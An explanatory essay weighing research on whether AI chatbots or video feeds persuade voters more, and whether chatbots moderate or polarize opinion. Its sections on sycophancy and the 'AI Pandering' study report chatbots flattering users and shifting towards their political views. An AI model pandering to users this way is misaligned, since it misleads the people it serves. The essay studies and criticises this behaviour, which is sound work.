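The experiments on chatbots and on video feeds used different issues, participants and measures, so their results can't show which format persuades better. Researchers at Yale University compared the two directly by recruiting people from one pool and randomly assigning some to a chatbot that argued for a policy and others to a video that did the same.

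### A tie in the first experiments

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A person first has to receive a message and can then accept or reject it. Most chatbot experiments measure only acceptance.

In the first experiment, in December 2024, 5,198 people each talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video or watched something unrelated. The chatbot and the video both argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. In the video, a teacher talked about excellent students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. The researchers chose the video because it had been very persuasive in earlier research.

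Support for the policy rose by 15.5 percentage points after the conversation and by 15.7 after the video. Five weeks later, the gains were 6.9 and 7.0 points. The model pretended to be Nicole, a teacher from El Paso, for half of the chatbot group, but this made no clear difference.

A second experiment, in March 2025, used advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, because campaigns rarely get three minutes of anyone's attention. It covered three issues, had 5,267 participants and used the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

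| Position argued | Shift after chatbot | Shift after video |
|---|---|---|
| For in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Against a $15 federal minimum wage | 12.5 points | 9.7 points |
| For letting transgender people use the restroom that matches how they live | 6.0 points | 9.8 points |

Across the three issues, the chatbot and the video differed by only 0.1 points. The only gap too large to easily attribute to chance was on transgender rights, where the video did better.

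### Newer models, same advertisement

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two further studies with 19,145 participants and seven models. Only the first, in August 2025, compared chatbots with video. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points on average and the video by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised opposition to the increase by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video.

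Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that the models have become more persuasive as their general abilities have improved. The immigration result is odd evidence for that, because the older Claude model had also moved support by 20.3 points. The gap between chatbot and video opened because the same 43-second advertisement gained only 13.5 points in August, down from 19.1 in March.

The August comparison is still fair, since the chatbot and video groups came from the same pool. Perhaps the August participants were harder to persuade, and the older model would have done worse with them too. They were more favourable to the policy to begin with, which left fewer people to win over. Or the video's March result may have been high by chance. Another test of the video would help, but the researchers left it out of their second study because chatbots had already proved more persuasive.

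### The advertisement that didn't play

The minimum-wage figure for video, 9.7 points, comes from a different experiment, run in March. In August, participants saw a blank page instead of the advertisement because of a technical fault, so the researchers moved them into the comparison group.

The August participants were slightly younger on average, and more of them were women. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the March participants who most resembled the August ones. If an advertisement moved people under 40 by 4 points and older people by 12, its average effect would be 8 points in a sample where half the people were under 40. In a second sample where three-quarters were under 40, the expected effect would be 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 12 = 6 points.

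The real adjustment used ten characteristics, including age, sex, race and political views, and reduced the effect from 9.7 points to 5.9. That is a big drop for two samples that differed only slightly. The reported margin of error also fell by half, although reweighting usually increases it. The method can't correct for anything the researchers didn't measure, such as a change in the news between March and August. The chatbots are ahead by 3.9 points with one figure and 7.7 with the other.

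### Which models persuaded most

Anthropic's Claude models had the largest average effects in both studies. In the second study, in November 2025, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from August.

| Company | Immigration, August | Minimum wage, August | Both issues, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22.4 points | 15.9 points | 18.7 points |
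| Google | 20.9 points | 14.1 points | 14.7 points |
| OpenAI | 19.0 points | 11.7 points | 15.6 points |
| xAI | 18.8 points | 12.7 points | 11.8 points |

Even xAI's Grok 4 beat the immigration video by more than 5 points. The companies' ranking depends partly on the instructions given to the models. GPT-5 moved people by 20.4 points when the researchers told it only to persuade, and by 11.0 when they told it to rely on information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people by 17.4 points with the first instruction and 20.3 with the second. On average across all the models, the information instruction had no advantage, although it had worked best in the large British experiments.

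To find out why, the researchers had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion techniques. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association with how much people's views changed, while citing sources and numbers had almost none. This doesn't show that calls to action persuade people, because a chatbot may suggest one only after someone starts to agree.

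In November, all four models had larger effects when arguing for the liberal position than against it. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models argued better for that side or people who began on the conservative side were easier to persuade.

### A long conversation against a short clip

The typical August conversation had seven turns, and the chatbot wrote 614 words. The immigration advertisement lasted 43 seconds, long enough for a speaker to say about 110 words at a normal pace. Reading 614 words takes two or three minutes, not counting the time the participant spends typing, so the video may well have persuaded more people per minute of attention.

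But longer messages don't always have a larger effect. On the tuition question, the three-minute video in the first experiment did no better than the 43-second advertisement in the second, although the two experiments had different participants. On immigration, the older Claude model, which the researchers had told to keep each reply under 60 words, matched the newer models with less than half as many words.

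The experiments also tested only one or two videos per issue, all chosen by researchers. A chatbot that is more persuasive than one advertisement about tuition might be less persuasive than another. The speakers were strangers to viewers and lacked the familiarity that seemed to help creators persuade their followers.

The experiments also didn't use a recommender to choose the videos. TikTok might have found each participant a clip that suited them better, or it might have stopped showing the advertisement after enough people swiped it away. Participants had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds, whereas people can leave a video in a feed at any time. The experiments therefore compare a campaign advertisement with a requested debate, and neither is typical of how people use TikTok or ChatGPT.

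### How large an audience a video needs

If a message raises support by 20 points, it wins a net 20 supporters for every 100 people who receive it:

people persuaded = people reached × effect

To persuade as many people as a chatbot, a video would have to reach a larger audience, in proportion to the ratio of their effects. On immigration, that ratio is 20.3 / 13.5, so the video would have to reach about 1.5 times as many people. The table shows how many people each would have to reach to persuade 1,000.

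| Issue | Chatbot audience | Video audience | Video audience ÷ chatbot audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, August 2025 | 4,900 | 7,400 | 1.5 |
| Minimum wage, August 2025, adjusted video effect | 7,400 | 16,900 | 2.3 |
| Minimum wage, August 2025, unadjusted video effect | 7,400 | 10,300 | 1.4 |
| Transgender rights, March 2025 | 16,700 | 10,200 | 0.6 |

Given the margins of error alone, the immigration ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 1.9. These ratios are small compared with the differences in audience size that are common in politics, where one popular clip can have a hundred times as many viewers as another.

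### What it costs to persuade one person

A campaign that owns neither a chatbot nor a video platform has to pay to reach people. Its cost per person persuaded is the cost of reaching one person divided by the share of people reached who are persuaded.

Chen and colleagues tested this by buying Meta advertisements that invited people to talk with a chatbot. They spent about $200 and reached 14,523 accounts, but only 55 people typed anything. Each conversation cost $3.68, including the cost of running the model. Assuming a lasting effect of 5 points, meaning that one person in 20 stays persuaded, the cost was $74 per person persuaded. Offering participants $1 each lowered that cost to $53, although 59 percent of those conversations contained no reply from the user. Recruiting through a survey company would cost $48 per person persuaded.

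For the video, the researchers used a price of $50 per 1,000 views and the same lasting effect of 5 points. They then assumed that only 1 percent of that effect would survive outside a survey:

$0.05 per view / (0.05 × 0.01) = $100 per person persuaded

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because the researchers assumed that all of its effect would survive, but only 1 percent of the video's. The 1 percent was the lowest answer in a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners. The median answer was 14 percent, which would cut the video's cost to about $7. Applying 14 percent to the chatbot as well would raise its cost to between $340 and $530. Even at 1 percent, Google's listed prices of $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views would put the video's cost at $5 to $16.

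Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the two formats differently. Their figures are a reasonable first attempt to include the cost of attention, but they are poor evidence that chatbots are the cheaper way to persuade voters.

There is better evidence that it is hard to find people willing to talk. Of 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation, 73 typed at least two messages. At that rate, showing the invitation to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations, while YouTube estimated that a month of advertising would reach 42 million viewers. The trials were run in early 2025, and more people may now be willing to discuss politics with a chatbot, but most of them would probably use ChatGPT or Claude rather than a campaign's own bot.

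### How often politics comes up

AI companies and video platforms already have an audience, so their potential influence depends on how often politics comes up. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in the autumn, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude were about elections and nearly 6 percent were about politics more broadly. The broader figure includes school research on public policy and help with government services.

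The measured share of political conversations depends heavily on how they are defined. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, by Free Systems, used data from April and May that sort conversations by main subject. Politics and public records made up about half a percent of conversations, roughly the same as home furnishing. In states that held primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20 percent relative to other states. Only 3 percent of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

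On Election Day, about 10 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). That is about ten times the election share in the autumn sample. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Chatbots may therefore be most able to influence votes in the last few days, in contests that voters know little about.

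In the creator field experiment, 7.4 percent of the YouTube videos people watched were political, a share similar to the broader Claude figure. According to Free Systems, Facebook executives used to say that about 6 percent of their feed was political, though that figure covers all kinds of posts.

People watch many more clips than they have chatbot conversations, so similar political shares can still mean very different amounts of politics. In the creator experiment, the political share was about 70 videos in four months. Someone who has ten chatbot conversations a week would have about 170 in that time. At Anthropic's autumn rates, about ten of those would touch on politics and perhaps one would be about an election. That is about seven political videos for every political conversation, well above the 1.5 or 2.3 videos needed to match one conversation.

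But those videos don't all favour the same party. If 40 of the 70 favour one party and 30 the other, the second group may cancel much of the first group's effect, leaving a net difference of ten videos. A chatbot with a consistent slant would lean the same way in all ten conversations, so it could have more influence than the feed. However, most political conversations aren't debates. Someone who asks where to vote gives the chatbot little opportunity to argue, and a long video may contain more argument than several chats.

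### Which conclusions hold up

The greatest uncertainty is how much of each effect survives in everyday life. If the same fraction survives for both formats, the audience ratio on immigration stays at 1.5. If not, it changes:

audience ratio = 1.5 × (share of chatbot effect that survives / share of video effect that survives)

The experts' guesses for video ranged from 1 to 60 percent. The basic-income field experiment is a rough guide for chatbots. People who encountered its hidden arguments shifted their views about a fifth as much as people who had an open conversation.

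| Chatbot effect that survives | Video effect that survives | Video audience ÷ chatbot audience |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% | 10.7 |
| 20% | 14% | 2.1 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.5 |

In the first case, a video would need almost eleven times the chatbot's audience, and in the last, only half. According to surveys, TikTok's regular U.S. news audience is about 2.5 times as large as the audience for election information from chatbots, which is enough in the middle case but far too small in the first. But neither survey measured how many people received a persuasive message, so the surveys can't settle the question either.

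It is therefore too early to say which format changes more minds in everyday use, or which does so more cheaply. There is much better evidence that both can change opinions by several points or more once people are paying attention, and that the difference between them is then modest. In the four comparisons in the audience table, neither format had more than about 2.3 times the effect of the other. The two formats could easily differ by more than that in either how many people see a message or how much of its effect carries over outside a survey.

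## Whether chatbots moderate views and feeds polarize them

If chatbots move people towards the centre and video feeds move them apart, the two could have opposite effects on a country even if they change the same number of minds. The journalist John Burn-Murdoch argued roughly this in the Financial Times on 28 March 2026. He said that social media spreads radical views, while chatbots "nudge people away from the most extreme positions", as quoted in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*.

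His evidence on social media came from an earlier column, in which he showed that the radical right and left are over-represented among people who post there. But people who see those posts don't necessarily adopt their views. In the experiments on feeds, slanted YouTube recommendations hardly changed policy views, and hiding hostile posts on X made people only slightly warmer towards the other party.

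### How the Financial Times tested chatbots

Burn-Murdoch started from tens of thousands of Americans' answers about policy and society in the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) names as his source. He didn't put these people in front of a chatbot. According to a critique by James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026), he had language models play the users, gave half of them beliefs drawn from the survey, and let them discuss politics with the leading chatbots. He then estimated each user's view after the conversation with a weighted average:

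view afterwards = 0.8 × view before + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

On average, every chatbot moved users away from the extremes. Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, which pushed most people to the right but moderated hardline conservatives. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guided them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. The pattern held when the chatbots had information about a user's politics, and after Burn-Murdoch adjusted for which chatbots each party's supporters use.

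Grok's political slant is the least settled of these results. The Decoder reported that Grok gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones in the Washington Post's test, and a later version mostly recommended Republicans. Rosen-Birch doubts that "centre-right" fits a model that once called itself "MechaHitler".

### Why chatbots might favour expert opinion

The philosopher Dan Williams had made a similar argument a few weeks earlier in an essay called "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion". Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes him calling social media "a democratising technology" and language models "a technocratising force", meaning that language models return influence to experts. On social media, views that editors and officials used to keep out can find a large audience. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Williams thinks this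 helped populists mainly because voters saw how many others shared those views and could organise around them, and that viral fake news mattered less.

Chatbots differ from video feeds partly because of how companies make money from them. A video platform earns money from attention, whether or not a clip is true. An AI company sells a tool that people use for work, and it will lose customers if the tool gets tax law or drug doses wrong. Williams therefore expects AI companies to keep making their models more accurate, which on most factual questions means closer to what experts believe.

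Grok is Williams's hardest test case, because Elon Musk wanted it to be less progressive than its rivals. Hvylya reports that Williams cites a study in which Grok's fact-checks on X "roughly correspond to those of professional fact-checkers" when it could search the web. Grok also labelled Republicans' posts as misinformation more often than Democrats'. This suggests that an owner can't easily make a chatbot both useful and wrong about facts. An owner has more freedom on questions of value, as xAI showed when it changed Grok's system prompt in July 2025.

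Companies also have a competing commercial incentive to build chatbots that agree with users. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50 percent more than other people did, and users trusted and preferred those chatbots. Few customers will cancel a subscription because a chatbot agreed with them about immigration, though they do notice errors such as a wrong drug dose.

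### The assumption behind the 20 percent

Rosen-Birch objects mainly to the weights in the formula. Burn-Murdoch justified them with the large British persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but those experiments measured what happens when researchers tell a chatbot to change someone's mind. They don't show that every user moves a fifth of the way towards whatever a chatbot says.

Under the formula, a user at 5 on a five-point scale who talks with a chatbot at 3 moves 0.4 points, to 4.6. In a field experiment on universal basic income, Velez and colleagues found that one openly persuasive conversation moved people 0.49 points, while eight weeks of occasional hidden arguments moved them 0.05. The formula's weight of 20 percent is therefore plausible for a debate but far too high for everyday use.

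Under the formula, users also always become somewhat more moderate when the chatbot is less extreme than they are, because their new position is an average of their old one and the chatbot's. On an invented scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), a chatbot that answers −1 to everybody moves a user at +9 to +7.0 and a user at −9 to −7.4. The gap between them shrinks by a fifth, from 18 points to 14.4.

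Real people can also react against a chatbot, a possibility the formula excludes. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked with chatbots that argued from a political stance. Moderates seemed the easiest to convince, and some people with extreme views held more firmly to them when the chatbot disagreed. This finding comes from an exploratory reading of the conversations, so it is only tentative evidence of who might resist.

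Rosen-Birch goes too far in accusing Burn-Murdoch of "completely ignoring" sycophancy, since the column says the results hold after accounting for it. In the invented example, a chatbot that shifted its answer by half a point for every point of difference between users would still narrow the gap by a tenth. Only a chatbot that followed users point for point would leave the gap unchanged. The simulation is reasonable evidence that chatbots' answers are milder than the views of hardliners, but it does not measure changes in anyone's opinion.

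### Moderation or one shared push?

In the same example, the average of the two users moves from 0 to −0.2. The chatbot has made them less extreme and more left-wing at the same time. Someone who started at 0 wasn't extreme and has only moved left.

Critics worry that feeds show people different things, but chatbots can raise the opposite concern, that everyone hears the same thing. In a feed, a clip that pushes one viewer to the left may offset a clip that pushes another to the right. If a chatbot's answers to millions of people lean the same way, only rival chatbots that lean the other way can offset them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* calls this danger "manufactured consensus" and points out that users may not notice the influence of a tool they regard as neutral.

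A shared lean may also grow as people talk to each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people who exchange opinions through an AI that alters them slightly, for instance by rewriting their posts. In a simple version of such a model, suppose everyone's view is 20 percent their own original opinion and 80 percent the average of what they hear, and the AI shifts every message one point to the left. Opinion settles where the two influences balance:

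final shift = 0.8 × 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 4 points

The shift is four times what the AI adds to any single message, because people pass on views that have already shifted. The numbers are invented, and real people also hear much that AI has not influenced.

Whether it is good for a chatbot to push its users towards the same view depends on the question. If many people wrongly believe that vaccines cause autism, a chatbot that moves them all towards the evidence is teaching them. On a question of values, such as how many immigrants to admit, moving everyone towards the same view would be political influence, even if that view were moderate.

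### Chatbots that come round to the user

The strongest evidence against the view that chatbots moderate people's opinions comes from *AI Pandering*, a Vanderbilt University study (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026). The study used DeepSeek to play five characters, from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive, who discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT and Grok. The characters argued for their views without stating their ideology. In 60 to 90 percent of conversations, the chatbots moved towards the character's initial view. They also recommended different news sources to left-wing and right-wing characters, which could drive people further apart even after the conversation.

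That percentage may be unreliable because DeepSeek, which played the characters, also decided whether the chatbot had agreed. It had instructions to win the argument and to end the conversation with a code word once it had convinced the chatbot, so it may have counted polite concessions as agreement. A separate model checked the transcripts and found that the characters mostly held their own positions.

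The chatbots' factual answers changed less than their tone. After the conversations, the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT answered with a clear "no" about 60 to 70 percent of the time after talking with the far-right character, compared with over 85 percent for centrist and liberal ones. But whichever character it had talked with, it almost always said that vaccines don't do more harm than good, and it named the same cause of global warming. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt to the user where they can hedge without saying something plainly false. These results fit Williams's argument fairly well on settled science but poorly on contested politics.

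Bisbee and colleagues consider their estimates an upper limit, because the characters expressed their politics more clearly than most users do. They therefore also examined 7,674 real political conversations with older ChatGPT models, leaving out requests for a particular political perspective. They scored the user's and ChatGPT's wording from −1 (only liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (only conservative terms, such as "illegal immigrant"). When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher.

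So ChatGPT followed its users' language about a third of the way. If its positions followed users' positions to the same degree, the gap between two users would still narrow under Burn-Murdoch's formula, by about 14 percent instead of 20. Pandering and moderation can therefore occur in the same conversation, when a chatbot leans towards the user but is still milder than the user. However, word choice is a rough guide to position, and many of the users' scores were ambiguous, so ChatGPT may have followed its users more than a third of the way.

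Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* cites a Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than 2,000 people across 70 countries, in which social platforms were nearly three times as likely as AI to make respondents doubt their beliefs. About 77 percent wanted AI to do better at offering other viewpoints and corrections.

The survey was about mental health and AI, so many of those beliefs may have been personal rather than political. Doubt is also a poor measure of moderation, because a misleading clip can make someone doubt a true belief and a chatbot can leave someone more certain of a moderate one.

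### Chatbots built to disagree

Several experiments have measured polarization in people who talked with a chatbot. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had chatbots argue against the most extreme political view held by each of 1,035 American adults, on subjects such as gun regulation and aid to Ukraine. Afterwards these people held less extreme views than people who had chatted about something non-political. Their feelings towards political opponents improved more when the chatbot also acknowledged their view, asked questions and listened, though a blunt chatbot could moderate their opinions without improving those feelings.

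The result depends on people's initial views. Arguing against an extreme view moves a person who holds it towards the middle, but the same argument could move a moderate away from the middle.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested the effects of a chatbot's party and its opinion separately. They gave 1,983 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot that spoke as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. The table compares each group's affective polarization with that of people whose chatbot shared their party and agreed with them. Affective polarization beforehand averaged 47.5 points out of 100.

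| Chatbot's party | Chatbot's opinion | Difference in affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own | Disagreed | −3.1 points |
| The other | Agreed | −5.3 points |
| The other | Disagreed | −3.0 points |

An opponent who agreed with people made them warmer towards the other party. A fellow partisan who disagreed with them mostly made them cooler towards their own party, which is a less appealing way to narrow the gap between their feelings towards the two. The fellow-partisan result disappeared when the researchers counted only participants who had correctly recognised the chatbot's stance.

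Participants' own opinions didn't change in any group. At least four weeks later, the groups no longer differed in affective polarization. Every group in the experiment had a political conversation, so part of each earlier difference could come from the agreeing chatbot making people more polarized.

Most Americans avoid such conversations with real opponents. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* that people would spend almost ten minutes contemplating their own death to avoid three minutes with a live member of the other party, but only about five minutes to avoid a chatbot playing one.

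In four further studies, participants did talk to such a chatbot. After discussing environmental policy for ten minutes, they judged the other party's views more accurately and felt 4.3 degrees warmer towards it. The simulated Republican was less environmentally minded than the average real one, but Democrats still learned from it because their own picture of Republicans had been even less accurate. In another study, people chose between talking with a real opponent and spending three minutes thinking about death. Of those who had first discussed immigration with a simulated opponent, 67 percent chose the conversation, compared with 61 percent of those who had chatted about cats and dogs.

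The warmth faded quickly here too. In the last study, which included only Democrats, warmth rose by 0.46 SD right after the conversation, but a week later the difference was 0.05 SD and could have been due to chance.

In all of these experiments, researchers built a chatbot for the study, instructed it to oppose the participant, claim to belong to a party or speak for the other side, and paid people to keep talking to it. ChatGPT doesn't present itself as a member of a party, and few users ask it to argue against their strongest conviction. The experiments show that a chatbot can reduce polarization for a while, but they are weak evidence that the chatbots people use are doing so.

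Chatbots might instead have little effect in either direction. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, because most people will keep seeing little political news and lasting changes in public opinion are hard to produce. The weak effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion supports that prediction.

### When each outcome is likelier

A chatbot is most likely to moderate opinion when it gives everyone its default answer. Personalization works against this, but only if the model can tell what a user thinks. TUN's *Personalized AI Chatbots Risk Becoming Yes-Men* describes a study in which a user's conversation history made models mirror political views more only when it revealed something about those views. Participants said the models guessed their politics correctly about half the time. That may help explain why memory had so little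 effect on slant in the audit of real ChatGPT accounts. The mirroring could become stronger if models guessed better or users stated their politics.

In the simulations in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), like-minded groups drifted away from the neutral point, and adding a language model with neutral instructions brought them back towards moderate positions. This works only while the model's answers differ from what the group already thinks. Kim and colleagues found that people were less satisfied with conversations that broke their expectations, which gives companies a reason to avoid disagreement. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings could end up removing the disagreement that made those conversations useful.

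In the long run, whether people use the same chatbots may matter most. If nearly everyone uses a few similar models, the main concern is the lean those models share, but if Democrats and Republicans choose different ones, chatbots could divide people much as partisan media do. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers.

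User feedback could then widen the difference. Törnberg and colleagues took pairs of identical open models and trained one copy on simulated feedback from a 90 percent Democratic audience and the other on simulated feedback from a 90 percent Republican audience. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies chose different answers 12 percent of the time for a Mistral model, 21 percent for an OpenAI model and 41 percent for a small Qwen model. On average, each copy had moved towards its own audience.

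The team also simulated 5,000 users and four models that began almost alike. Users chose the model closest to their politics, and the models learned from the users who chose them. Small initial differences could grow into lasting ones, but only if users cared enough about political fit and the models adapted strongly enough to their users.

Real audiences are less divided than 90 to 10, and nobody has shown that people switch chatbots over differences like those this training produced. Companies can also prevent the split. In a smaller test, the two copies disagreed on 32 percent of questions when each learned from its own audience, but on only 4 percent when both learned from the whole public. If companies trained chatbots that way, everyone would again get much the same answers, and, as Törnberg and colleagues point out, someone would have to decide whose preferences those answers should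 reflect.
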